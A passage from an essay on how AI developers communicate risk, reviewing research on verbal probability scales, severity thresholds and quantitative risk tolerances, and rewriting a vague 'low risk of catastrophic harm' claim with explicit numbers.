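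Some of the confusion may have come from the wording of the sentences. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as one saying that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. Readers who lose track of the negatives will give a high probability for a word that means a low one. The median for "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers in the sentence and 17% with them, still well above the official 10%.

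However, later studies with other sentences and scales had similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an international survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. The table shows the share of readers' best estimates that fell inside the official range.

| Study | Scale | Word, with any table elsewhere | Word and range in the sentence | Range only |
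|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues | IPCC | 47% | 59% | – |
| International survey | IPCC | 27% | 40% | – |
| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 64% | 82% | – |
| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The 47% in the first row includes readers who had no table at all.

Separate tables have little effect partly because people often don't open them. Wintle and colleagues report that participants in the international survey clicked the link to the table for only about one sentence in eight. In their own experiment, fewer than half of the participants with a link ever used it.

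That experiment tested ICD 203, the standard for US intelligence reports, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. The 924 participants read eight sentences from real intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each. Wintle and colleagues calculated how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 points with the official range. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

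The average overlap was 32% for readers with no guide, 39% for those with a link to the table and 40% for those who could see the numbers by moving the mouse over the word. It was 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets in the sentence.

The 32% figure understates how well readers did, because 59% of the best estimates in that group were already inside the official range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, point out that the measure penalises precision. A reader who takes an official range of 40–60% to mean 45–55% scores only 50%, even though 45–55% is entirely inside the official range. When they reanalysed the data with a measure that doesn't penalise precision, all the scores rose, but the format made the same difference.

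### Are the words still needed?

If numbers are enough to convey the meaning, a writer could leave the words out. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people, who read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some forecasts used a word from NATO's scale, some used a word with its numerical range, and some used only the range. The range worked equally well with and without the word.

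When people saw only a word, their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, although nearly all of them had just seen a table that put "likely" above 50% and "unlikely" below it. More than a third of them answered between 49% and 51%, perhaps because they didn't know. Without these people, the medians fell inside the official ranges. Of the people who saw only a numerical range, such as "60% - 90%", 31% still gave a best estimate outside it, so some of the errors in all these studies probably come from inattention.

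Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations should drop probability words such as "unlikely", partly because a range in brackets after the word is ambiguous. In "unlikely (10–40%)", the numbers may define the word or show how uncertain the analyst is about this event. If they define the word, an analyst who is confident that the chance is 12% would still print 10–40%. Without the word, the range can only show the analyst's uncertainty about the event.

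Another reason is that adding a number doesn't remove every misreading. When asked for an "unlikely" outcome, people tend to pick one more extreme than any on record. In four experiments, *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) found that people still preferred such outcomes when a number followed the word. Someone who reads that a failure is "unlikely (20%)" may therefore prepare as if it will never happen, although it should happen one time in five.

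Yet *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, a conference paper on the same problem, reports that people's estimates were more accurate when they were given both the word and the number than when they were given the number alone. The evidence clearly favours including numbers, but it doesn't settle whether to keep the words too.

### Using readers' own meanings

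An organisation could base its scale on what readers already think the words mean, instead of teaching them a scale. Budescu recommends this for the IPCC. He and his colleagues used Americans' everyday readings of four words to set new ranges, then checked those ranges against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fit the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

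Some of that improvement comes from widening the ranges. Budescu considers the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow, and readers' estimates are more likely to fall within a wider range. If "very likely" meant anything from 0% to 100%, every reader's estimate would agree with the scale, but the term would give them no information about the probability.

Wintle and colleagues, who built a similar scale from the answers of 809 people, only call the idea "tempting". They doubt that people know how they themselves use these words. They also found that averaging many people's answers moves the values for extreme words towards the middle, and suggest that some words may have to be reserved for ranges such as 0–1%.

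Estimates of AI catastrophe are often below 1%, and fixed scales can be too coarse to distinguish such small probabilities. On NATO's scale, a 5% chance and a 0.005% chance are both "highly unlikely", although one is 1,000 times the other. The European scale for side effects of medicines has narrower steps, from "very common" (above 10%) to "very rare" (up to 0.01%). The scales also conflict, since a 12% chance is "very common" in a medicine leaflet and "very unlikely" in a US intelligence report. British guidance on the medicine scale, quoted by Harris and colleagues, recommends using its words only alongside the numbers. That seems right for AI too, because people don't have enough words for small probabilities.

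### Thresholds and examples for severity words

A severity word needs to be defined by a threshold or a list of example events. California's law and OpenAI's framework use thresholds, while Anthropic mostly explains "catastrophic" through examples such as the destabilization of global systems.

A numerical threshold is easier to check than a verbal definition. After an accident, two people who disagree about whether it was "severe" can count the victims. But a number of deaths leaves out other kinds of harm, so writers add a second threshold for financial losses and perhaps a third for damage to infrastructure, and then have to decide how many dollars are as bad as one death. Some harms, such as the loss of fair elections, have no natural unit of measurement.

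Examples can cover such harms, and they help people who can't picture a loss of $100 billion. But every event has many features, and an example doesn't show which ones matter. If a policy gives Covid-19 as an example of a catastrophe, the reader doesn't know whether it qualifies because it killed millions, closed schools or damaged the world economy. An extreme example also does little to locate the threshold. Even if readers know that deaths are what count, they can't tell from Covid-19 whether 50,000 would be enough.

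Examples and a numerical threshold work better together, if the examples are close to the threshold. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case gave one such example on each side of their $1 billion threshold for severe harm, with CrowdStrike's outage above it and Knight Capital's trading loss below it. The two events give readers a sense of how much harm the threshold represents, and readers can use the number to classify cases in between.

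No experiment seems to have compared thresholds with examples. The closest evidence comes from surveys by Caldera and Wirasinghe, in which people given dictionary definitions of words like "disaster" and "catastrophe" distinguished fewer levels of severity than people given none. Those definitions contained no numbers, so the surveys provide little evidence about numerical thresholds. But the studies of likelihood tables suggest that a threshold should appear in the same sentence as the word, since many readers won't look for it in an appendix.

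A vague description of an outcome may also make a likelihood word harder to interpret. In the 2009 experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre contribution to sea level. Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the sentences could explain this, but they still advise writers to define an event as precisely as possible before giving its probability. This is sensible even if vagueness didn't cause the difference, because nobody can estimate the chance of "catastrophic harm" without deciding what it includes.

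### A maximum probability for a stated harm

Many organisations rate risks with a matrix, which has rows for likelihood and columns for severity. The matrix shows which combinations count as "low" or "high". If the rows and columns are labelled only with words, two people can put the same risk in different boxes.

A quantitative risk tolerance replaces a label such as "catastrophic" with the highest probability of a specific harm that an organisation will accept over a set period, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. The limit is usually stricter for worse outcomes. A limit of 1 in 100 million per year for an incident that kills a million people would allow the same expected harm, 0.01 deaths a year. Someone who thinks a single huge disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths would make that second limit stricter still.

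A tolerance can also turn a degree word such as "meaningful" into a number. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model makes a biological attack possible. It estimates that ten groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of success without the model. The yearly chance of an attack without the model is then about 1 in 5,000. A model that raises each group's chance by half adds 1 in 10,000, so this company would find uplift unacceptable above 1.5 times. With 100 groups, the limit would be 1.05 times. These numbers are invented, but a company would need real values for its tolerance, the number of groups and their chance of success without the model.

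The limit also needs to specify what it covers, such as a single model or all models combined. If fifty models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 1 in 200. Each developer could stay within its own limit while the public faced a total risk that nobody had accepted.

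Governments and companies have agreed to something similar in principle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies may base these thresholds on a model's capabilities or estimates of risk, among other things. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cite Koessler and others, who argued in 2024 for basing them primarily on likelihood and impact. Raman and colleagues recommend matching the likelihood of an outcome to its severity and leaving a margin of safety, but they deliberately draw no red lines. The twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored badly on this point.

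*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation decides how it will judge risks before it analyses them. This order matters because a company that estimates the risk first can pick a limit just above its estimate.

### "Low risk of catastrophic harm", rewritten

Suppose a company writes, "Our model poses a low risk of catastrophic harm." With invented numbers, it could say this instead:

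> We estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that, during 2027, our model will cause a single incident that kills at least 1,000 people, or give help without which such an incident would not have happened. Our 80% confidence range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, meaning we would expect four out of five independent teams with all our evidence to reach an estimate inside it.

| Original | Rewritten (numbers invented) |
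|---|---|
| "low" | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, overall 1 in 1,000 |
| "risk" | Probability |
| "poses" | Causes, or gives help without which the incident would not have happened |
| "catastrophic harm" | One incident with at least 1,000 deaths |
| No period | The year 2027 |
| No confidence level | 80% |

Readers can now compare the statement with a limit, whereas the original sentence would have sounded equally acceptable whether the risk was above the limit or within it. If the company's tolerance were 1 in 2,000, its overall estimate would be twice the limit, but the bottom of its range would be well within it. The company should therefore say in advance which figure it will use.

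The confidence level matters because the truth may lie outside the range. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the right figure is above 1 in 500, and that it averages 1 in 200 in those cases. Those cases contribute 1 in 2,000, half of the overall estimate. If a company published only the range, readers would not see this contribution.

The period a probability covers can still confuse people. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate a hypothetical town near a volcano, and many poorly understood how the probability related to its period. The company could add the equivalent probability over ten years.

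The rewritten statement also covers less than the original seems to. It leaves out five incidents with 300 deaths each, and it doesn't distinguish 1,000 deaths from human extinction. The company would need further statements to address both gaps.

### Do numbers feign precision?

A figure like "1 in 1,000" looks like a measurement, so readers may trust a guess more than they should. A newspaper may also quote the figure without its range. The IPCC chose words partly because its scientists often disagree about probabilities and a single value can't sum up their uncertainty.

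That is a good argument against publishing 0.104%, but not against publishing a range. A range can be as wide as the evidence requires, and readers notice the width. In the 2009 experiment, participants who saw narrower ranges than the official ones typically gave ranges 11 points wide for "very likely", compared with 23 for those who saw the official range. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to match the precision of a statement to the precision of the evidence. Writers can't do this with the word "low" alone, because it reads the same whether they have excellent data or none.

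Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which Barnes, a Canadian intelligence official, had his unit add scores such as "1/10" to its forecasts. His staff resisted at first because numbers, especially percentages, might look like scientific calculations. Barnes reports that the staff got used to the numbers and that the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgements. He was promoting the idea, so he may have judged it generously.

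Using numbers may also protect forecasters' reputations. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) found in *When unlikely outcomes occur* that when an "unlikely" event happens, forecasters lose the least credibility if they gave its probability as a number, whether a single value or a range.

### Estimates without data

No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these reports discuss, so developers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare or new disasters rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. In the biological attack example, the acceptable uplift fell from 1.5 times to 1.05 times when the number of groups rose from ten to 100, and a company may not know which number of groups is closer to the truth.

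If a company lacks the data to say that a risk is below 1%, it also lacks the data to call the risk "very low", unless it uses that phrase for risks above 1%. If its honest estimate ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, publishing that range would be embarrassing, but it would show readers how uncertain the company is, which they can't tell from "very low".

Numbers also let people find mistakes. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, fewer novices completed the central tasks than the forecasters had predicted. Nobody can check a 1 in 1,000 forecast of catastrophe in this way, but a company can test some of the estimates behind it, such as how often its monitoring misses planted sabotage attempts.

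A very wide range is harder to deal with. If a company only has to keep the bottom of its range below a strict limit, almost any model will pass. If it has to keep the top below the limit, it may be unable to release any advanced model, and its staff will be tempted to narrow the range until the model passes. Outside reviewers with access to the evidence can make that manipulation harder, but they can't remove the uncertainty. Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and for erring on the side of safety when data are limited. I think that is reasonable for a limit that triggers extra safeguards, but a limit that forbids a model needs stronger evidence because a mistake would do more harm.

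### Who decides what is intolerable?

How much risk is acceptable depends on the benefits, who receives them and who would be harmed, so even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't settle it. Most of the people at risk have no say in a company's decisions. If a company publishes its own risk tolerance, readers could mistake a political choice for an engineering standard.

This is a reason for the public to set the limit, as with DeepMind's undefined "severe harm", but it doesn't justify the company withholding its own estimate. Raman and colleagues want a wide range of people to deliberate about the thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define thresholds too.

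Even a company that only calls a risk "very low" has decided that the risk is acceptable if it releases the model, and without a number the public can't tell how much risk it accepted. Estimating a risk can't be fully separated from setting a limit on it, because someone has to choose which harms to estimate. A company that counts only deaths has left out lost jobs and unfair elections before any legislature sees its figures. So the public also needs a say in which harms companies have to report.
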